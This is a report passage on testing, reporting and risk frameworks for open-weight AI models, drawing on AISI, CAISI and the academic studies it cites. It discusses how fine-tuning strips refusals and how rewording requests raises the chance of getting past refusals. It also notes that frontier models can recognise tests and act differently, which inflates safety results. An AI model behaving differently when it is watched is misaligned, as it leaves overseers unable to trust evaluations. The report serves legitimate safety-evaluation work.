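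Systematically comparing a model with existing alternatives prevents two mistakes. One is to treat a model's ability to explain how a virus spreads as a reason to withhold it, although textbooks explain this too. The other is to assume that a model adds nothing because it scores no higher than a rival, although it runs on a laptop and the rival needs a rack of servers. But Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that testers often have trouble agreeing on a baseline.

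In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a useful baseline for testing hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed models released earlier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, and the hardest eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience.

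GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026.

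These figures can help a developer judge how much risk a new model would add, but they don't measure that marginal risk directly. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on a test can still be more useful to a criminal, because nobody monitors a downloaded copy. When AISI tested the open-weight models, the only refusals were occasional ones from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Price matters too. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Someone planning thousands of attacks might care more about that difference than about a few points on a test.

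AISI's figures might also understate or overstate what the models can do in practice. The institute did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

A good evaluation would compare the new model with at least two baselines. One is the best open-weight models already available, modified in the same way as the new model. The other is closed models with their safeguards on, as ordinary customers use them. For biology, it would help to add a baseline of people with only a search engine and textbooks, because the question is often whether a model helps novices at all.

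### Small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues point out in their own study that marginal risk has a flaw as a measure, because a series of releases could each add very little risk but together take open-weight models to a dangerous level.

Suppose that a score of 80 on some test indicates serious danger, that the best open-weight model scores 60, and that developers agree to release a new model only if it adds less than five points. If seven releases in a row each add three points, the last scores 81, even though every developer has followed the rule. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, and nobody can lower it because the weights stay in circulation.

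Basing test requirements on a comparison with closed models causes a similar problem, because the closed frontier moves. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that exceed that frontier, standardised tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This makes sense only while frontier models are harmless. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Zhang. If closed models improve further, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview could count as well below the frontier and qualify for simplified testing.

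If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would reach that level between August and November 2026. However, AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

The best response is to measure absolute risk as well, as Wallace and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's High threshold is absolute, since it depends on whether a model could help a novice create a biological threat and doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. Developers could also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of January 2025, to detect gradual increases. Tse and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing whether the accumulated increase in capability should change the threshold for release.

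A developer is right that withholding its model protects nobody if a rival's model is already as dangerous. But showing this requires evidence that the rival's model can do the same things after tampering, at a similar cost, and a pair of ordinary benchmark scores can't provide that. The argument also doesn't justify being the first developer to release a model that dangerous.

### Which attacker should a test assume?

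The worst case depends heavily on who has the weights, from a student with a laptop to a government laboratory. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who don't modify weights; skilled developers with one server and public tools; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

If the concern is that a novice might make a weapon, testers of an open-weight model should still modify it as an expert would, then judge how much its answers would help a novice. A professional team can strip the model's safeguards once and upload the result for novices to download. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came close to this in biology, assuming an attacker with a seven-figure budget and using a threshold based on help to novices.

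Zhang proposes describing the assumed attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would set these before starting, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see the results. Otherwise a developer could test against a weak attacker, find little danger and leave readers to assume that the result applies to a strong one.

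Even a well-specified attacker leaves the worst case uncertain. Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, tamper-resistant training, tampering evaluation, staged release and tracing models after release. Four concern tampering evaluation:

- **Common benchmarks.** Two recent toolkits test models under several kinds of tampering, but none covers the whole range, so results from different studies are hard to compare.
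- **Choice of modifications.** Most research covers fine-tuning, but compression, merging and distillation can also weaken safeguards.
- **Choice of attacks within each kind.** The data, settings and length of training can all change the result. Nobody can test every combination, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely skip.
- **Scale.** Hosting sites carry far more models than anyone can test by tampering with each one.

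The uncertainty grows over time. Weights released today will still be available in five years, when attackers may have better training methods and tools for connecting models to other software. Tests before release can't include techniques that haven't been invented. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised abilities. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make the results of even a careful test too reassuring.

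Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic had not released the weights, it could still monitor the model and tighten its safeguards later. The developer of an open-weight model in the same position would have to settle the doubt before release or accept it permanently. It should at least state what kind of attacker it tested for and how much money and time it spent, so that readers don't take a failure to find danger within that budget as proof that the model is safe.

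### How much testing is proportionate?

RAND's "proportional evaluation" is a proposal for how developers should test open-weight models, whereas proportionality in EU law limits what authorities may demand of anyone, whether or not their models are open. The two are easy to confuse, particularly because Paskov and her RAND colleague Sunishchal Dev have co-written papers on both.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how the legal principle might apply when the EU requires developers of the most advanced models to test them. The lead authors work at the European AI Office but write in a personal capacity. A requirement has to pass three tests:

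- **Suitable:** the evaluation provides useful information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, relate to a specific risk and meet scientific standards.
- **Necessary:** no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes money, staff time, and access to sensitive parts of the model.
- **Balanced:** the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information.

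A tampering evaluation seems likely to pass the first two tests for an open-weight model with systemic risk. Mougan and colleagues say that an evaluation must account for how people can access a model, and people can modify open weights. A less burdensome evaluation probably wouldn't give the same information, since refusals can hide what a model can do.

The third test depends more on the developer. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity, its release strategy and how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". A seven-figure tampering study might be a reasonable burden for Alibaba but plainly excessive for a university. But a developer that chose open release can't reasonably complain about the extra tests it requires.

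To avoid excessive burdens, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model towards the flawed code, so a model that fails it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and seems to cost the most. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first and ask for the others if the model did well.

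This approach needs a change for open weights. A cheap test can rule out danger only if the model fails for lack of ability, but the released gpt-oss failed the biological weapons test because it refused. A regulator who stopped there would have wrongly treated the failure as evidence that the model lacked the ability. The first cheap test should therefore use a version that doesn't refuse, which the developer can make and keep private. Testers can then follow the steps Mougan and colleagues describe, skipping the expensive fine-tuning if this version is still far from dangerous and doing it if the model is close.

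The legal principle applies only where the law requires testing. Model A falls just below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so unless the Commission designates it, nobody can require its developer to run a tampering evaluation under Article 55. Running one would still be sensible, because Model A used more than twice as much training compute as gpt-oss, according to the estimate derived from OpenAI's figures.

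### What smaller developers can afford

Most people who publish models don't need a seven-figure testing budget, and most couldn't afford one. Model B, the appliance fine-tune, is an example. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could download Model A, which is already public, so B's marginal risk is whatever it adds to A. Training on customer support records about washing machines adds very little. B's developer should test whether that training weakened the model's refusals, because that affects ordinary users, but has no reason to repeat A's tampering evaluation.

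The answer would be different if B's developer had used the closed model X to write 400,000 examples about virology or software flaws. B might then have dangerous knowledge that A lacked, and the original tests of A would not cover it. A small developer can check for this fairly cheaply by running the same dangerous-capability tests on both models and comparing the scores, as long as refusals don't hide the difference.

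For the three models in the chain, a proportionate plan might look like this:

| Model | Tests before release | When to do more |
|---|---|---|
| A: large base model | Dangerous-capability tests on a version that doesn't refuse, with and without a web browser; the same tests on the best existing open-weight models | If the scores approach a danger threshold, fine-tune for the worst case and bring in outside testers |
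| B: appliance fine-tune | Refusal tests on A and B; a quick check of ordinary abilities | If the new data covers biology, chemistry or hacking, compare A and B on dangerous-capability tests |
| C: compressed and merged copy | Refusal tests on C and on both of the models it came from | If the other model in the merge has specialist knowledge in a dangerous field, test the combination |

Merging or compressing existing models can weaken their safeguards, and a merge might combine one model's specialist knowledge with another's general ability. Developers may overlook these risks because they did no training and think there is nothing to test. Casper and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether these problems happen often enough to matter.

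Repeated testing can also take less work than it sounds. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. If A's developer publishes version 1.3, trained on new coding data, it should repeat the hacking tests but can probably skip most of the biology tests.

Shared tools would help small developers most. If one developer published its harmless test questions and the software for running them, smaller ones could reuse both. The most dangerous questions would have to stay with vetted testers, and government institutes such as AISI are well placed to run them. AISI already tests leading open-weight models, but its July comparison covered models whose weights were already public. The same tests would be more useful a month before release, while the developer could still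 change the model.

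## How should evaluation results be reported so that others can check them?

To check a test result, someone else needs the same model and a full account of what the evaluator did. Open weights provide the model, but the account is often missing, even though small changes in a test's settings can alter a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

### What a reader needs to know

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, has produced some of the most detailed public reports on open-weight models. Most of the examples below come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

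| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version itself. |
| Prompts and settings | GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. |
| Tools and budget | CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, software and limits on text. |
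| Number of attempts | A model that fails nine times and then succeeds can do the task. |
| Grader | Another model often does the grading and can make systematic mistakes. |
| Uncertainty | Two scores a few points apart may not reflect a real difference. |
| Who ran and paid for the test | Developers have a reason to prefer good results, and outside evaluators may have interests too. |
| Tests left out | Z.ai published no results on hacking, on safeguards or on whether outsiders can hijack the model when it works as an agent. |

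Evaluation reports need to give the number of attempts and successes as well as the average result, because these counts can change the conclusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, but it completed the whole attack once. One success in ten is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

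The same two assessments give different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI reported 21.4% in early July. The joint assessment gave 24% about two weeks later and did not explain the change. The difference is small, but a reader can't tell whether it came from chance, new settings or another way of counting.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. A result for a user who asks once doesn't apply to a user who asks in hundreds of ways.

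### What a refusal rate means

Suppose Model C's card reports that the model refused 190 of 200 harmful requests (95%). If those requests are a random sample of a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate on the whole set is about 91% to 97%.

The card doesn't say what happens when someone asks again. If each attempt succeeded independently 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

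1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

That is 40%, but independence is doubtful. The model might always answer the same ten requests and always refuse the other 190, in which case asking again would gain nothing. Each of these patterns would give about 190 refusals if the tester tried every request once:

| Pattern | Requests answered at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance of an answer each time | 40% |
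| 20 requests have a 50% chance each time; the other 180 have none | 10% |
| The model always answers 10 requests and never answers the other 190 | 5% |

People who repeat a request word for word have at most about a 40% chance of success, because any differences in success rate between requests lower the figure. Real attackers change the wording and learn from each refusal, so their chance could be much higher.

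The confidence interval is also accurate only if the results are independent. If the 200 requests were 20 questions, each phrased in ten ways, the model might respond the same way to all ten phrasings of a question. The test would then contain only 20 independent cases, and the interval would widen to about 76% to 99%.

The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the grader. ISED warns that a model counting refusals can misclassify answers in one direction. If people reread the 190 "refusals" and found useful partial answers in six of them, the refusal rate would fall to 92%. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

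A refusal rate also applies only to the kind of request tested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build attacks but stated no such purpose.

A more useful entry for Model C, again with invented numbers, would be:

> We sent each of 200 requests to C's 4-bit file ten times at the default temperature (the setting that controls randomness). C refused 95% of the 2,000 attempts but answered 24 of the 200 requests at least once. When testers could reword each request up to ten times, they got answers to 60 of the 200. The requests cover 40 topics, and results for each topic are below. A model graded the answers. People rechecked 300 and disagreed with its grade on nine. We ran and paid for the test ourselves.

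The temperature matters because at zero the model would give nearly the same answer every time, so ten attempts would reveal little more than one.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two recent proposals with similar names try to standardise this reporting. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form that the developer fills in and publishes wherever people can get the model. The form lists the languages and the types of input and output tested, such as text or images. For each capability or safety result, it gives the ability or risk, the benchmark, the metric and the score. The developer should give a score for "zero-shot" prompting, in which the model sees no worked examples, and may add scores for other methods. A final field holds footnotes.

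The evidence for EvalCards is a survey of earlier research and three case studies. One case study covered OLMo 2, which belongs to an unusually well-documented family of models, but Dhar and colleagues still had to search cited papers and benchmark websites to find out which metrics its developers had used. Six of the nine capability results on the finished card have no zero-shot score. The case studies show that the information is hard to collect, but nobody had yet tested whether readers understand the cards or whether developers would fill them in.

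*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically gathers published results and shows readers what is missing. The system also records which part of a benchmark a score comes from. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to a result that the firm Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced questions in MATH-500, a smaller version of the test.

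The system then shows whether the report includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be compared with other reported scores. Policymakers can read a plain-language version, and researchers can see which fields are missing.

| | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | June 2026 |
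| Form | A short document for one model | A website covering thousands of models |
| Who fills it in | The developer | Mostly software |
| Evidence behind it | A literature survey and three case studies | A review of 52 papers, about a dozen interviews and an audit of about 100,000 results |
| Main weakness | No fields for exact weights, number of attempts, uncertainty or who ran the test | Can't recover details that nobody published |

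The audit behind Evaluation Cards covered 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% were reported without at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have given the settings in the text of a technical report, where the software missed them, so the real gap could be smaller.

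Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. However, the threshold does not account for chance variation, and in the paper's second count, which covered all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had such differences. The audit is therefore better evidence that people rarely repeat tests than of how often repeated tests disagree.

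EvalCards, with fields added for the details in the first table, is the more practical choice for a small developer. If developers published the card in a machine-readable format, systems like Evaluation Cards could collect the settings instead of reporting them as missing.

### What open weights let outsiders check

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three obstacles to drawing scientific conclusions from closed models.

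- **Versions change.** Between March and June 2023, updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their accuracy at identifying prime numbers by as much as 60%. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests, because OpenAI has retired the versions that researchers used.
- **The model is only part of the product.** Hidden instructions, filters and web search may all affect an answer, so a tester can't tell how much of a result comes from the model itself.
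- **Closed products mostly return only text.** Testers usually can't see the probabilities the model gave to other possible answers, which they need for many measures of confidence.

Open weights largely remove these obstacles for anyone measuring a model's behaviour or comparing it with another open model. The tester can keep a fixed copy, run it without the developer's filters and read its full output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues still advise recording the download date and source, hardware and software, since all of these can affect whether a result is repeatable.

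A closed model is still enough to show that something is possible. If it writes a valid mathematical proof, anyone can check the proof without access to the model.

Outsiders can't check everything on a model card with the weights alone. If the developer tested its hosted service with filters on, a person who has only the weights can't repeat that test. Outsiders also can't tell from the weights which tests the developer ran but didn't report. They may need the training data to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions, or why it learned some behaviour.

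Michaelov and colleagues point out that testers who can't afford to run a large model can buy cheap access from a hosting company. But a host may run a compressed version of the model or add its own filters, so testers should name the host they used. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers.

### When an outside body repeated the tests

In DeepSeek's own evaluations, its open-weight model V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

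Most of this disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. CAISI repeated DeepSeek's run of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result. On CAISI's own figures, V4 Pro also did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. It fell behind mainly on tests that weren't in DeepSeek's report:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
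| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% |

CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the hacking puzzles, so that figure is less certain than the others.

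CAISI calculated an overall lag of eight months using a statistical model borrowed from school testing. The model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including hacking and abstract puzzles. The lag would have been shorter with more weight on mathematics.

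The GLM-5.2 assessment is a better example for reports to follow, because it sets the developer's claims beside CAISI's findings on each subject. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests, and CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight one. Z.ai also placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6, which scored about 60%. The assessment also states that Z.ai reported nothing on hacking, agent security or safeguards.

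CAISI has interests of its own. When NIST announced the centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The government has since renamed the centre, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks.

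That is a reason to look closely at CAISI's choice of tests, but not to dismiss its results. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and published its settings. It also reported findings that favoured DeepSeek, such as V4 Pro costing less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. UK AISI, using partly different tests, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's on short tasks. The strongest check would be for an institute with no stake in American or Chinese companies to run PortBench, but CAISI would have to share the questions.

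### Selective reporting and safetywashing

A developer that runs thirty tests and publishes the best ten can mislead readers without publishing a false number. The choice of prompts can mislead them in the same way. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for stereotypes about four groups: Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women. They used several occupations, phrasings and settings, and counted words associated with stereotypes.

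For every group, the rate was above 5% when the model continued a story and below 5% when it wrote a human resources memo. An auditor with a 5% limit could have passed or failed the same model by choosing a different kind of prompt. Vladimirova and colleagues also note that many audits discard refusals, which hides whether a model refuses some groups more often than others.

The best remedy for selective reporting is to publish the list of tests and prompts before running them, and then report every result. If evaluators change the method, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Publishing the list first can't stop a developer from trying the tests in private and then listing only the ones that went well. With open weights, though, outsiders can run the missing tests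 themselves, as CAISI did.

A developer can safetywash even with full disclosure, by reporting every result from tests that could never have revealed a problem. A score of 99% means little if every current model gets 99%. Dhar and colleagues describe a related practice, "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a reporting rule with incomplete or flattering information.

An average can hide a serious weakness even when nobody intends to mislead. OLMo 2's developers reported a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets. A model could get that average by scoring 80.6 on each dataset, or by scoring 95 on five and below 9 on the sixth, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had a particular problem with, say, toxic language. Leaving out the separate scores was probably an oversight, given how much OLMo's developers publish.

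To guard against safetywashing, a developer should name the harm each test concerns, report results separately for each category, and state in advance what score would delay the release. Stating that score is the most useful step because it shows whether the test could have affected the release decision. A developer can still choose a lenient threshold, so the report should also explain the choice.

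### Training on test questions

Some public tests include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for to filter the test questions out of training data. This works only if developers look for the string, and people who copy the questions may omit it.

Keeping test questions secret is a stronger defence. ISED recommends holding back a large share of them, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. NIST (2026) has started a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data. Questions are easier to keep secret when a model's weights are open, because evaluators can run it on their own servers without showing the developer the questions, whereas questions for a closed model usually pass through the developer's computers.

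When test questions are secret, readers can't check them for mistakes or bias, and other researchers can't repeat the test without access. Some questions are only partly secret, such as the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, which a few outside parties may have seen.

A lower score on a secret test doesn't prove that a model memorised the public one. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the secret PortBench, but the tests involve different kinds of programming, and V4 Pro may just be worse at the kind in PortBench. It would be more convincing to write new questions in the style of the public test, check with people that they are equally hard, and compare the model's scores on the two sets.

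### Models that recognise tests

Tse and colleagues warn that models can tell tests from real use. Readers of a report therefore can't tell from a high refusal score alone whether the model recognised the test. Reuel and colleagues list test awareness among the issues that evaluators should address before an evaluation starts.

Testers could look for the problem by sending Model C the 200 requests as a plain list of questions, then hiding each one in a long conversation about ordinary work. If C refused 95% in the first setting and 80% in the second, the card should give both figures. The drop would not prove that C recognised the first test, since a long conversation might weaken refusals for other reasons. Equal scores wouldn't rule out the problem, because C might have recognised both tests.

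Testers of an open-weight model can also read its full reasoning and report how often it mentions being tested. That count is a minimum, because the model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Until better methods exist, developers should describe how realistic their tests were and avoid presenting a refusal rate as a prediction of how the model will behave in use.

### When only vetted readers should see the details

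Evaluators should withhold details that would help someone cause serious harm or would spoil the test. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need the full findings to fix the model.

Open weights change which evaluation details are safe to publish. Publishing the details of a flaw in a closed model does less harm once the developer has fixed it, but the developer of an open-weight model can fix only future versions. An evaluator may therefore have to withhold a dangerous method for as long as people use the old copies. There is less reason to withhold prompts that get past refusals, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The dangerous knowledge itself most needs protection, such as correct answers to questions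 about making weapons, or working attacks on software that its users haven't yet updated.

A public report can still include a good deal about a secret test. ISED suggests explaining how the evaluators made and checked the questions, and giving harmless examples where possible. CAISI did part of this for its 30 hacking requests by describing the activities they covered without printing the requests, but described its biology questions only as "select sensitive biological queries". Readers learn that GLM-5.2 answered more of these than American models did, but not how dangerous the answers might be. A second vetted institute could run the same questions and publish whether it got the same result.

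Most evaluations contain nothing this sensitive. Model B's developer could publish nearly all of its 500 refusal prompts without the answers and withhold the rest so that no one can train a later model on the whole test.

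## How can a risk management framework be adapted to open release?

A risk management framework sets out how an organisation finds risks, measures them, decides which ones to accept and acts on the rest. The best-known general framework for AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for risk and what rules they follow.
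- **Map:** work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and keep watching after release.

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. Developers of the most capable models do this in their own frameworks by setting thresholds, which are levels of risk or ability at which they commit to adding safeguards, delaying release or stopping work.

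Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, sorts models into three risk levels. A model is "high" risk if its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe such as a chemical attack. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Every other model is "moderate or lower". Meta will release a high or critical risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

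Some of Meta's thresholds are numerical. To test hacking ability, Meta starts with simple puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high until Meta runs harder tests. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model completed an attack on a realistic corporate network within ten attempts without setting off an alarm.

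### The steps that assume control

Frameworks like these mostly assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers.

| What the framework assumes | Steps that depend on it |
|---|---|
| The developer decides who gets access | Checking customers' identities, keeping risky features for trusted users, closing accounts |
| The developer can see how people use the model | Detecting misuse, reporting incidents, checking whether the safeguards work |
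| The developer can change or withdraw the model | Fixing faults, restoring an older version, switching the model off |

NIST's Manage function depends on the last two assumptions. Under this function, organisations should monitor a system after deployment and have a way to deactivate it if it does not work as intended. The developer of an open-weight model can do both for its own hosted copy but not for copies that others run.

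Open release weakens the other functions less. A developer can still map risks, test for them and assign responsibility before release, so it has to use the release decision to control much of the risk that it would otherwise also manage through monitoring and withdrawal. Governance also becomes harder because, as Casper and colleagues point out, open-weight models often pass through many developers in several countries, which makes it difficult to establish who is accountable for a harm.

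### Six stages, adapted for open weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework as a companion to the general Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They identified the steps in its six stages that need the developer's control and proposed replacements for them. Their framework covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier, so it would not apply to a small fine-tune like Model B.

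| Stage | What fails under open release | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: what could go wrong? | A list based on the developer's own service misses what strangers do with the weights | A list that adds hidden misuse, tampering, accidental damage to safety training and faults that spread to derivatives |
| Thresholds: how much risk is too much? | Limits that count on access controls and monitoring to absorb some of the risk | The same unacceptable outcomes, but action at a lower level of ability |
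| Analysis: how large is the risk? | Tests of the product as shipped, and direct monitoring afterwards | Tests on modified versions before release, and indirect signs of misuse afterwards |
| Evaluation: is the risk acceptable? | Restrictions on access that end when the weights come out | A choice between hosted, gated, staged and full release |
| Mitigation: how can it be reduced? | Identity checks, filters and oversight of where the model runs | Filtered training data, safety training that resists tampering, and controls on hosting sites |
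| Governance: who is responsible? | Internal committees with no authority over later developers | Separate processes at each company in the chain, public documentation and outside scrutiny |

At the identification stage, developers could easily overlook the risk that AI-generated content will lose its labels. A company that serves a model through an API can add a watermark to every image or text it generates. Someone who runs the model from downloaded weights can skip that step, or fine-tune the model to remove a watermark built into the weights. That makes fake images and mass-produced phishing messages harder to trace.

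The indirect signs at the analysis stage provide weaker evidence than monitoring but are better than nothing. If people keep trying to make the hosted version of Model A write phishing emails, others are probably trying the same with downloaded copies. The developer can also test popular derivatives if their makers have published them.

Tse and colleagues recommend releasing filters with the weights, even though anyone can switch them off. Filters prevent some accidents, deter unskilled attackers and give downstream developers something to build on.

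The governance replacements are the least developed. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could check users' identities, but people can share weights elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance among its own people, which doesn't cover the outsider who uploads Model C. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

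### Why the thresholds are lower

The framework takes its "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from the general framework. It then uses four dimensions to judge how close an open-weight model comes to them:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what rules people run the model. With open weights, this could be a hospital, a bank or an unregulated private project.
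- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a given harm possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

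A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable in two years, if defences improved faster than attackers did.

Open release makes the first three dimensions worse. A closed developer can choose its users, but publishing the weights gives everyone access, including experts who can strip the safeguards and share the modified model with novices. So a level of ability that would be acceptable behind an API may be too high for an open release.

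A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a closed model for some serious crime. The developer's monitoring stops 95% of them, and the model is capable enough for 2% of the rest to succeed:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 crime a year

If the developer published the weights, nothing would stop the 950 attempts that monitoring would have caught. To keep the number of successes at one, the model would have to be weak enough that only 0.1% of attempts succeeded, a twentieth of the earlier rate. The real numbers are unknown, and monitoring may well stop far fewer than 95% of attempts, in which case the two thresholds should be closer together.

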